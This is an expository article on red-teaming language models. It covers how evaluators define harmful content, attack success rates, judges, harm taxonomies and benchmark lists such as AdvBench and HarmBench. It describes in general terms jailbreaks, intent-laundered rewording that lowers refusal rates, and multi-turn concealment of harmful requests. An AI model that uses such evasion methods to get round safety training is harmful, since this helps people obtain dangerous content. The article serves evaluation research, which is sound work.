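# Red-teaming language models: defining the harmful content to test for

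## What red-teaming is and why it needs a definition of harm

Red-teaming is a way of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. To red-team a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, testers usually write inputs meant to draw out harmful content and check the responses. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the name to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled Soviet behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists took up the practice, simulating break-ins to find weak points, and AI developers adopted it from them. By 2024 every major developer claimed to red-team its models in some form, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety.

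Red-teaming came to language models from computer security, where a tester who breaks into a network can usually prove it by showing a copy of the confidential file, and a colleague can repeat the break-in. Harmful text comes with no such proof. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's own red team, reports that testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade an ordinary security flaw, whereas harm in a model's output is often subjective, and assessing it takes a detailed policy that covers many situations. A red team for language models therefore has to define for itself what counts as a successful attack.

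A single attempt runs as follows. The tester sends a prompt, meaning any text that a user might enter, to the target model, which is the language model under test. The target model returns a response. A judge then decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model working from written instructions. After many attempts the evaluator reports the attack success rate, or ASR, the share that the judge counted as successful:

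$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is a prompt, $R_i$ is the response to it, and $J$ is 1 if the judge counts that response as a success and 0 if not. With 26 successes in 520 attempts, the ASR is 5%. The hard part of measuring ASR is defining when $J$ should be 1.

### Searching for failures and measuring a rate

Red-teaming can mean either searching for failures that nobody has foreseen or measuring how often a model fails in ways somebody has already described. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that AI red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings about weak points, and that researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers and rank models by them.

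Bullwinkel and colleagues want to keep red-teaming separate from measurement, which they assign to benchmarks, the standard sets of test items that evaluators run on every model. A benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure harms that people recognised when they wrote it. When a model gains a new ability, someone has to look for the new harms it could cause. To examine persuasion, Microsoft's team connected a model to speech software and tested whether the combination could talk a person into a scam. Finding one harmful response doesn't show how often it occurs, because language models are probabilistic and the same prompt may not produce a harmful response on the next try.

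In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, fifteen of them doctoral students. Twenty described the work as exploring a vast space of possible prompts, and two as detecting a kind of content defined beforehand. But people exploring prompts also have to recognise when one has produced harmful content. Two interviewees could not say whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics on request has infringed copyright, so they could not tell whether the attack had worked. Another was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research.

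Finding a harmful response and estimating how often one occurs also support different conclusions. One harmful response that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of producing it, while a run of harmless responses is almost no evidence against that capability. How strongly a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, supports a low rate depends on how common the harm would otherwise be, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful response at rate $p_u$ and a safer one at half that rate, $p_s$. The chance of a clean result in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p_u)^n$ for the risky model and $(1-p_s)^n$ for the safer one, and the ratio of these chances measures how far a clean result should shift the evaluator's belief. With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is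 about fourteen times likelier from the safer model, which is substantial evidence. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is only about 1.3 times likelier, so the evaluator has learned very little.

Kaur also points out that a harm rate depends on the model, on how testers elicit responses, and on the rule they use to score them. A stricter judge that flags borderline responses raises the rate even if the model hasn't changed. A harm rate of 3% therefore means that the judge counted 3% of the responses as harmful, and early studies of language models counted quite different things as harmful.

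### How early studies decided what was harmful

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues set out to replace handwritten tests. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a classifier predicted whether each reply was offensive. No person could read that many replies, so the classifier determined what counted as harm. The researchers had trained it on an existing collection of conversations in which paid adversaries provoked chatbots. The classifier marked 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. A different way of generating the questions pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of those questions contained the same word, so the higher rate came largely from repeating one approach.

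Perez and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement. A flawed classifier raises false alarms, which people can check afterwards, but it also misses failures, which is worse because nobody reviews the replies it passes. This is hardly a problem for some harms. For example, a short program can detect text in the format of a social security number. Offensiveness has no fixed format, and it is only one kind of harm, so a politely written fake news report could easily pass an offensiveness test.

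In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) largely let people decide what counted as harmful. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks, each a conversation with an AI assistant. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The instructions asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave sample topics, but the researchers deliberately did not define "harmful" because they considered it too complex and subjective. The open instructions brought in material that a narrow definition might have excluded, such as subtly unethical advice and requests about animal abuse. When reviewers later sorted a sample of the attacks by topic, "Other" was a common label.

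Each worker decided what counted as a successful attack. About fifty prolific workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect their standards. To see how far such standards differ, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the five-point ratings to a yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Some of the disagreement was therefore about degree, but a good deal of it was about whether the attack had worked at all. The researchers listed "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?" among the questions for the field to settle.

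In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected to starting with a ready-made classifier. They argued that if a developer already has a program that reliably spots bad output, the developer can use it as a filter, and red-teaming adds little. In realistic cases, the team has only a rough idea of what failure looks like, so it is searching for a "vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". They proposed that a team first sample what the target model produces in its intended setting, then use those samples to define and label failure, and only then attack.

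Their main experiment tried to elicit false statements from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and compared two classifiers for detecting them. The first was trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The second was trained on 20,000 of the model's own statements, which people had labelled as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team included the third label because they had read the samples and found that many were opinions or too vague to be true or false. They then ran the same automated search against each classifier. The first classifier marked 95% of the resulting responses as false, but the responses showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Most were toxic descriptions of violent events that made no checkable claim. With the second classifier, the search led to statements about US politics, on themes common in political misinformation,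 and the classifier marked 74% of them as false.

The comparison is good evidence against the borrowed judge. It is weaker evidence for the home-made one, because the 74% comes from the same classifier used to train the search, and that classifier had caught only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. The new definition also used common knowledge as its standard, so popular misconceptions, such as the claim that camels store water in their humps, could be labeled "true". That may be acceptable in a search for blatant errors, but it is awkward in a test of misinformation.

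### Lists, rules and judges

An evaluator testing a public chatbot for harmful misinformation can define what to test for by listing behaviours, which are descriptions of specific harmful acts, such as writing a fake news report about a company or writing fake customer reviews. An attack succeeds if the response carries out the listed behaviour. Alternatively, she can write a policy, which is a rule about what responses are disallowed, such as those that present a false claim in a form readers could take for fact. Any response that breaks the policy then counts, even if no one anticipated the case.

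In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) call the two approaches example-based and policy-based evaluation. They write the target model's response to a prompt $t$ as $\text{LLM}(t)$. An example-based judge computes $\text{Judge}(\text{LLM}(t), b)$, where $b$ is one behaviour from the list. A policy-based judge computes $\text{Judge}(\text{LLM}(t), p)$, where $p$ is a policy, so it has to interpret a rule rather than compare the response with a single description. Hu and colleagues favour policies, mainly because no fixed list covers every risk. The approaches can also support each other. For example, Ofcom advises red teams to define the harm clearly and to give examples of content that meets the definition.

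Applying a definition of harm requires a judge, $J$, which Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish from the success criterion, $s$. The criterion is the standard the evaluator means to apply. Where a company policy governs, it is roughly what an expert would conclude about whether a response violates that policy. The judge stands in for this standard during the test, so evaluators want to know about $s$ but can observe only $J$. The two can differ greatly, as in the GPT-3 experiment, where the ready-made classifier was meant to detect falsehood but rewarded violent text that asserted nothing. Even a judge that matches the criterion perfectly is not enough if the criterion is a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus". A text search would apply it without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

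Many researchers never write $s$ down. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and 18 left the definition to the judge model, which effectively supplied the criterion it was supposed to apply.

Wan and colleagues also give an example of this difficulty. Suppose the evaluator asks the chatbot to write a fake news story. The chatbot complies with a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, but notes that the story is false.

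It is unclear whether the attack succeeded. The chatbot was asked for fake news and wrote some. If "write a fake news report" is on the evaluator's list, the response arguably carries out the behaviour, and anyone could copy the headline and leave off the note. But it is hard to imagine a reader believing it, so the response looks harmless under a rule about claims that people could take for fact. Automated judges also give conflicting verdicts on it. The evaluator has to enter a 1 or a 0, but she can't determine which from the instruction to test for harmful misinformation.

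## Choosing the harm categories

An evaluator testing a chatbot chooses one or more harm categories, which are named classes of content or conduct that the test treats as harmful, such as misinformation, hate, fraud or help with weapons. Researchers call an ordered list of these categories, with their definitions, a taxonomy. Few evaluators write one from scratch. They borrow from social media platforms' rules, earlier research, AI companies' usage policies and law. Most of those documents had a purpose other than testing language models.

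### Categories from platform rules

Social media companies needed definitions of harmful content long before chatbots were common. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) draws on the published rules of six platforms (including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube), a United Nations human rights treaty, and advice from civil society groups and health experts. It sorts harmful content into thirteen classes in four groups: hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm (extremism and misinformation), and exploitation (such as scams and child sexual abuse).

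Banko and colleagues advise against building a definition on adjectives such as "hateful" or "toxic", because labellers read them differently. They cite a study of hate speech on Twitter in which labellers were shown the company's own definition and still agreed poorly. The best score was 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which about 0.667 is the lowest usable value. A team that worked from an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks reached 0.84 on a similar measure. The two studies differ in more than the length of the definition, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the typology, which spells out both what counts and what doesn't for most classes. For example, calling for violence against the followers of a religion is an identity attack, but attacking the religion itself is not.

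Rules for moderating posts need to be adapted for chatbots. The typology's self-harm class includes people's statements that they are hurting themselves, because moderators want to find them and offer help. In a conversation with a chatbot, the user makes that statement, so the evaluator needs a rule for the chatbot's reply. The typology also exempts slurs that members of a group use among themselves. That exemption can't apply to a language model because, as Rauh, Mellor and colleagues observe in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a model is never a member of the group.

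### Categories from company policies and law

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, so it is more relevant to an evaluator than a platform's rules for posts. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by a team from Virtue AI, Stanford and other institutions, derives its categories from 16 policies by nine AI developers and eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers manually listed every risk the documents named, line by line, and merged entries that differed only in wording. This produced 314 narrow categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. For instance, OpenAI's ban on tailored medical or legal advice without a professional's review falls under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which is part of "operational misuses" within "system and operational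 risks".

The 314 categories are somewhat less varied than their number suggests. The researchers formed 72 privacy categories by pairing each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, and 60 discrimination categories by pairing discriminatory acts with protected characteristics. Together these make up 42% of the list.

Every company in the study prohibits harassment, but they don't fully agree on what it includes. The taxonomy lists eleven forms, including bullying, threats, trolling and cursing, and no company's policy names more than six. Two companies that ban harassment may therefore disagree about whether a response that merely swears at someone is allowed.

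The sources disagree about whether to include "disrupting social order", which covers subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Of the 24 documents, only Chinese regulations and the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, include it. The researchers describe the pressure on companies to avoid some of this content as censorship. An evaluator who adopted all 314 categories could count criticism of a government as a harmful response.

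Governments and companies can also differ within one country. The White House executive order on AI of October 2023 warned against uses of AI that undermine workers' rights, worsen their jobs or subject them to undue surveillance. No company's policy mentioned these uses. The order was the category's only source among the documents, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies also revise their policies. OpenAI's 2024 version dropped the earlier entries on depictions of violence and on military uses. AIR 2024 therefore records what governments and companies prohibited or warned against in mid-2024.

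Even a current policy does not tell an evaluator which responses to count as violations. A ban on the unlicensed practice of medicine, for example, describes what a customer does, so the evaluator has to work out what a model would say if it took part. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for all 314 categories. Language models drafted prompts for each category, and human experts revised them until there were five to ten good ones. The team then added variants in wording and style, bringing the total to 5,694 prompts.

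One example from Zeng and colleagues concerns automated decision-making, a risk listed in EU, US and Chinese documents alike. The prompt gives a fictional customer's finances and asks the model to decide on a loan. Most of the models they tested gave a decision without warning against relying on it. A reader checking for offensive or dangerous content would find nothing wrong with such a response. It counts as a failure only because regulators worry about machines making these decisions.

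Zeng and colleagues also checked how many of the 45 broader categories three earlier benchmarks covered. HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older datasets, covered 32. None of them covered automated decision-making, a gap that matters if the evaluator wants to know whether a model complies with regulation. But the 45 categories come from a taxonomy produced by the same research effort. They include "disrupting social order", which none of the three benchmarks covered either, and leaving that out does not obviously make a benchmark worse.

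The way a taxonomy divides harms also affects the score. Each of the 314 categories received about the same number of prompts, so privacy and discrimination would get roughly two-fifths of the weight in an average over all prompts, simply because the researchers split those subjects into so many categories.

### Why the boundaries are hard to draw

After choosing a category, the evaluator still has to decide which responses belong in it. Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind set out six characteristics of harmful text that a test's designer should settle explicitly: how the harm is defined; whether it lies in unfair depiction, unfair distribution of resources or unequal performance; whether it occurs in one output or only in aggregate; the context; who suffers it; and which demographic groups it affects.

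Context includes the surrounding text, the application, and the users' language and culture. "They should all be killed" looks like a threat unless the previous sentence shows that the speaker is talking about experiments launched with a bug in them. A model that summarises a news article may have to repeat something that would be out of place in a customer service chat. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. In English, it replied harshly that his sight would inevitably be ruined and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. In Chinese, it told him not to worry and to use the phone freely. Both replies are bad, but they would fall under different categories, and an English-only test would find only the first.

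It also matters who is harmed. Rauh and colleagues distinguish the reader of a text from the people it describes, the person in whose name the model writes, and society at large. A stereotype can hurt people who never see it. A personal attack hurts its reader, but whether a given text does so may depend on who is reading, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. Tests can measure harms to society only indirectly. They can check whether a response endorses a conspiracy theory, but not whether such responses weaken democracy.

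Some harms can only be detected by comparing many responses. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model that makes doctors male much more often than not may reinforce a stereotype. A judge that reads one response at a time would pass each of these sentences, and the attack success rate would be 0% however skewed the model was. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, 13 measured harm in aggregate and only four looked for individually harmful outputs. Red-teaming, by contrast, tends to look for individually harmful outputs and miss aggregate harm.

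Harm can also build up over a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention chatbots that flirt, apply emotional pressure and carry on after the user has asked them to stop. Any judge might find many of these messages acceptable individually. Yet 19 of the 22 practitioners they interviewed worked only with single exchanges. Testing this way can also miss ordinary failures, because a model may refuse a dangerous request made all at once but grant it when the user conceals the purpose over several turns.

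Harms also differ in severity. Banko and colleagues treat abuse as severe if, for example, it expresses direct intent, threatens immediate harm, could cause death or lasting trauma, or breaks the law. By these criteria, a wish that someone falls ill is mild and a credible threat to kill is severe. An attack success rate doesn't reflect this distinction, since a mild insult and a workable plan for violence each count as one success. The evaluator can report severe cases separately only if she has defined them.

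Dual use, where the same information serves harmful and legitimate purposes, causes a different kind of disagreement. "How to build a bomb" is a standard test question, although Feffer and colleagues note that related information is available on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. Researchers keep asking it because developers have said their models should refuse, so an answer proves that a safeguard can fail, but not that anyone has gained a dangerous ability.

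Feffer and colleagues call such risks "dissentive", meaning that people may disagree about how to define them or how dangerous they are. Hate speech is another example. They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on both points and no context would make the content acceptable, and give leaked private data and phishing material as examples. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. They conclude that researchers have spent too much effort on content that may be acceptable in some contexts and too little on content that is never acceptable.

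The count depends on a classification that is open to dispute. Companies send their own staff mock phishing emails as training, so phishing text has a legitimate use. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two types. The distinction still helps an evaluator predict which of her results people will dispute. Few people will question that a model caused harm by leaking a customer's bank details, but she will have to defend classing an explanation of how an explosive works as harmful.

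### How practitioners set their definitions

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show how people who build these tests settle such questions in practice. They looked for people behind public red-teaming datasets, ranked them by downloads and citations, and invited 76. The 22 who accepted worked in eight countries, and all had a background in computer science. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about academic datasets than about red teams inside companies.

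Practitioners who reused a dataset mostly inherited its definition of harm. Two sampled from AdvBench, a popular set of harmful instructions, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Another filtered prompts with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which kept only prompts that fit Meta's categories. One of the AdvBench users favoured illegal suggestions over fake news about celebrities because he considered the illegal suggestions more serious. Another practitioner deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. His results would therefore rest on a different definition of harm from results on the full set, even though both would carry HarmBench's name.

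Participants who created datasets from scratch usually chose categories from established taxonomies, though some relied on their own judgement. A team studying stigmas collected examples from people and the literature, then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Two others worked from human conversations with models. One fixed 22 categories before testing began, and the other sorted the conversations into six types afterwards. Fixing the categories in advance keeps the test aligned with its purpose, while sorting afterwards can catch unexpected harms but makes the result depend more on how the researcher reads each conversation.

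Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the practitioners overlooked the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Most tested with a generic user in mind and did not ask whether a response would be worse for a child or an older adult. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming, although one said that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. The researchers recommend that evaluators define harms with domain experts and the affected communities.

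That would probably give each community better categories, but it would also produce many different tests. An evaluator who wants to compare models for a wide public needs categories that most of that public will accept.

### Testing what nearly everyone condemns

One solution is to leave out contested harms. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched on December 1, 2026. The index covers only "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use", which the firm's industry partners identified as their greatest concern. Artificial Analysis also developed a broader taxonomy with Nvidia and Microsoft, which has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The index includes only offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear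 and explosive weapons from this taxonomy. Artificial Analysis omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It plans to add these areas later.

The advantage is that buyers in many countries can accept the same verdicts. The index also includes harmless requests of the same types as the harmful ones, so a model cannot get the top score by refusing everything. But a high score is no evidence about whether a model flatters its users, manipulates them or treats some groups worse than others.

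It is also not obvious which harms belong on the uncontested list. Feffer and colleagues count leaks of private information as a risk people agree on and bomb-making instructions as one they don't. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, includes explosives in its index and leaves privacy for later because privacy harms depend on context. Offensive hacking doesn't fit "no legitimate use" well either, since security professionals are hired to attack their clients' systems. The harmless requests may help mark the boundary, but someone had to decide which requests were harmless.

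### Testing what a state prohibits

A government can settle disagreements over harm categories by issuing its own list. China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failings in sensitive services such as medical information. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

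The standard also describes a test, for which a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions from it, and at least 90% of the model's responses must be free of all 31 risks. Two smaller banks test refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one and at most 5% of those in the other. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid those subjects.

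These rules are less binding than they sound, because the State Administration for Market Regulation issued them as a recommended standard. The main text calls for the 90% rate, but the details of the question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". In a note to its translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

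The Chinese list and the Safety Index have surprisingly little in common:

| Harm | Safety Index at launch | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Tested | No entry of its own |
| Offensive hacking | Tested | No entry of its own |
| Child safety | Tested | No entry of its own |
| Self-harm | Tested | Closest entry: endangering another person's health |
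| Discrimination and bias | Left for later | Nine entries |
| Privacy | Left for later | Two entries |
| Subversion, separatism and harm to the national image | Not tested | Three entries |

Some of the missing harms would fall under broader entries in the Chinese standard, such as terrorism, pornography or "other content prohibited by laws". But the standard doesn't ensure that a provider writes any test questions about nerve agents.

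A state that writes its own list gets a test that matches its law and includes contested subjects that the Safety Index avoids. The list's definition of harm also serves the state. In China, a model may fail for helping a user criticise the government, which many people elsewhere would consider harmless or even valuable. Results on such a list are therefore hard to use in another country.

The single pass mark also doesn't account for severity. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on the promotion of terrorism. A model that failed all 50 and nothing else would score 97.5% on the full bank and pass comfortably. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

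Even an official list leaves evaluators to define much of the harmful content themselves. The standard describes misinformation as the "dissemination of false and harmful information" but doesn't define "false" or "harmful", so a provider would have to decide for itself whether the headline about the pizza-powered Tesla is harmful. The provider also has to write its own procedures and criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks.

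## Testing with a fixed list of examples

After choosing harm categories, an evaluator can test for them with a fixed list of behaviours. Most published red-teaming frameworks use this example-based method, and many researchers rely on the same few public lists.

### How the test works

The evaluator starts with a behaviour, $b$, such as writing fake customer reviews for a restaurant. She writes a prompt, $t$, meant to make the target model carry it out, or has a program write one. The judge then compares the response, $\text{LLM}(t)$, with the behaviour:

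$$\text{Judge}(\text{LLM}(t), b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response fulfils } b \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

With one prompt for each behaviour, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours for which the judge returns 1.

The prompt can be the behaviour $b$ itself, written as an instruction. Sending it unchanged shows whether the model refuses a plain request. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, keep the behaviour fixed and vary the prompt. In both cases, the evaluator uses $b$ as the starting point for the prompt and as the standard for judging the response.

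The verdict should cover only the behaviour being tested. If the chatbot declines to write the fake reviews but insults the user, the verdict should be 0. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether candidate judges made this distinction by including responses that carried out some unrelated harmful behaviour.

"Fulfils" also needs a definition. HarmBench counts any clear attempt as a success, even a malicious program with bugs, in order to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. StrongREJECT, another widely used test, replaces the 0 or 1 with a score that depends on how specific and convincing the response is, so a willing but useless reply gets a very low score.

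### How researchers built three of the lists

AdvBench was originally made to test an automated attack. For *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 harmful behaviours by hand and had a language model without the usual safety training produce more. Each time, they showed it five examples and asked for ten new ones. The paper describes 500 behaviours, but the published list has 520.

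AdvBench in effect defined harmful content as what the models of 2023 refused to produce. Zou and colleagues did not want to debate what a model should be allowed to produce. They noted that most models would refuse direct requests for the content on their list, and they thought the list might need adjusting as developers changed the restrictions on their models.

Mazeika and colleagues defined harmful behaviour more carefully for HarmBench. They used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide. They kept only behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out. HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 "contextual" requests with a passage of background, and 110 requests with an image. One contextual request is for an email persuading a fictional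 voter, whose profile is supplied, that a party stuffed ballot boxes.

The researchers also removed or altered dual-use requests. They wanted a good share of the list to involve harm that a search engine couldn't already enable. To check this, one of them sampled 20 behaviours from each of several lists and looked for answers on Google. They found answers for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of HarmBench's contextual items.

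Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a list of 313 prompts in six categories that the policies of five providers all forbid. They wrote some prompts themselves, generated others with language models, and took the rest from earlier lists, including about a tenth from AdvBench. Every prompt had to be distinct, simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer, and detailed enough that a person could easily evaluate the response. The major providers' latest models had to refuse it, and a person with internet access had to be able to write a good answer within an hour.

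That last rule, that anyone could look up the answers, is nearly the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues wanted from their contextual items. Souly and colleagues preferred such answers because evaluators can check them and because publishing a model's responses then reveals nothing dangerous. A success on StrongREJECT, like an answer to the standard bomb question, therefore mainly shows that a safeguard failed.

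Choosing prompts that models already refuse also limits what a list can find. Such a list works well for comparing jailbreaks, since each success means that the attack overcame a refusal, but it works badly for finding harmful requests that models already comply with. For example, the loan decisions in AIR-BENCH 2024 would not have qualified for StrongREJECT, because most models made them when asked.

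### What a fixed list offers

A fixed list saves work because the evaluator doesn't have to write and check new items for every model. Testing with one can also be cheap. Souly and colleagues report that they can run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts and score the responses with an automated judge in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. When they paid people to label responses, $2,500 covered only 1,361. Most of this saving comes from the automated judge.

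She can also repeat the test. If she runs the same items before and after a model update, a change in the ASR can't be due to different items. She still has to hold everything else fixed, which researchers often failed to do. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers on automated red-teaming. They also found that response length, which nobody had standardised, could change the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes the length and has each model always choose the most likely next piece of text, so the same prompt should produce the same response every time.

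A shared list lets researchers compare many attacks and models, which they could not do by combining papers that each used their own items. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model, no model resisted every attack, and larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family.

Developers don't always run the shared tests, though. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five benchmarks on 24 prominent models in November 2024. Only three of the models already had a published HarmBench result for their current version, and sixteen had no current result on any of the five benchmarks.

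When a list is widely used, its faults also spread to other work. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main lists derived from them. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), for example, took 18 of its 100 behaviours from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench and a related competition.

### Repeated items

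Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of AdvBench items. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the items were near-identical to another, and at 0.99 over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, meaning no other item resembled them that closely. In a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems, nearly 94% were unique.

The way AdvBench was generated probably explains much of this, because a model that sees five examples at a time can easily repeat something it wrote in an earlier round.

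An item counts as duplicated if it resembles just one other, so these figures don't mean that 89% of AdvBench is redundant. If all the duplicated items came in pairs, the list would still hold nearly 290 different requests. Short instructions that begin with the same few words may also score as similar even when they concern different crimes. But some of the repetition is obvious without a similarity score. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench.

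Those 24 items are enough to distort a success rate. Suppose model A gives bomb-making instructions whenever asked but refuses everything else on the list. Model B refuses to help with bombs but fulfils 24 unrelated requests, from fraud to hacking. The two get the same score on the full list, and very different scores once the evaluator merges the bomb requests into one item:

| | Full list (520 items) | Bomb requests merged (497 items) |
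|---|---|---|
| Model A: one weakness | 24/520 = 4.6% | 1/497 = 0.2% |
| Model B: 24 weaknesses | 24/520 = 4.6% | 24/497 = 4.8% |

An evaluator who cares about bombs more than anything else might want them to count 24 times, so neither column is simply correct. But nobody chose that weight for AdvBench, and an evaluator should choose it deliberately.

Duplicates also make a clean result less informative. In Kaur's example, the safer model was about fourteen times as likely as the other to produce a clean result on 520 prompts, but only if the prompts were independent. If the list were 104 requests, each worded five ways, and a model always treated all five wordings alike, the 520 prompts would be about as informative as 104, and the safer model would be only about 1.7 times as likely to produce a clean result.

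How duplication distorts the results depends on which requests the list repeats and how the model handles them. Golchin and Wetter argue that it makes models look safer than they are. This is plausible if the repeated requests are the notorious ones, which developers have most likely trained their models to refuse. In the example above, however, the duplicates make model A look much worse.

### Openly stated intent

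Many items also contain wording that makes the user's harmful intent obvious. Golchin and Wetter looked at the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many name a crime, such as "commit identity theft", or reveal the user's intent, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely use such wording because they know it invites a refusal. They found that models refuse far fewer requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT once it is removed.

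A low ASR on the original wording may therefore show only that a model recognises alarming vocabulary. The result is still useful because some people do ask outright, and a model that helped them would have a serious problem. Kaiyom and colleagues included the SimpleSafetyTests list as a rough lower bound, to check that models handle requests anyone would recognise as harmful. Passing that kind of test doesn't show how a model responds to users who hide what they want.

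Part of the trouble comes from using $b$ both to judge responses and to prompt the target model. The judge needs a blunt description of the harmful act, because a vague one would make responses harder to judge. The target model doesn't need to see that description, but evaluators often send it anyway, either unchanged or with extra text added, so the model receives an explicit statement of harmful intent along with the request.

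However, removing the blunt wording can make a request harmless, because sometimes only the stated intent makes it harmful. Chao and colleagues pair each of their harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a request to plan a fake charity that keeps the donations and a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model should refuse to plan the charity, but a journalist could reasonably want the description. An evaluator who rewrites an item to sound innocent has to check that fulfilling it would still do harm.

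### Items that are not harmful

Some published items fail that check. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a set of 160 prompts by Chu and colleagues, who had written ten for each of 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies. Even when sent unaltered, the prompts had "succeeded" 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant. In some categories the rate was as high as 94%. Rates this high meant that either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts.

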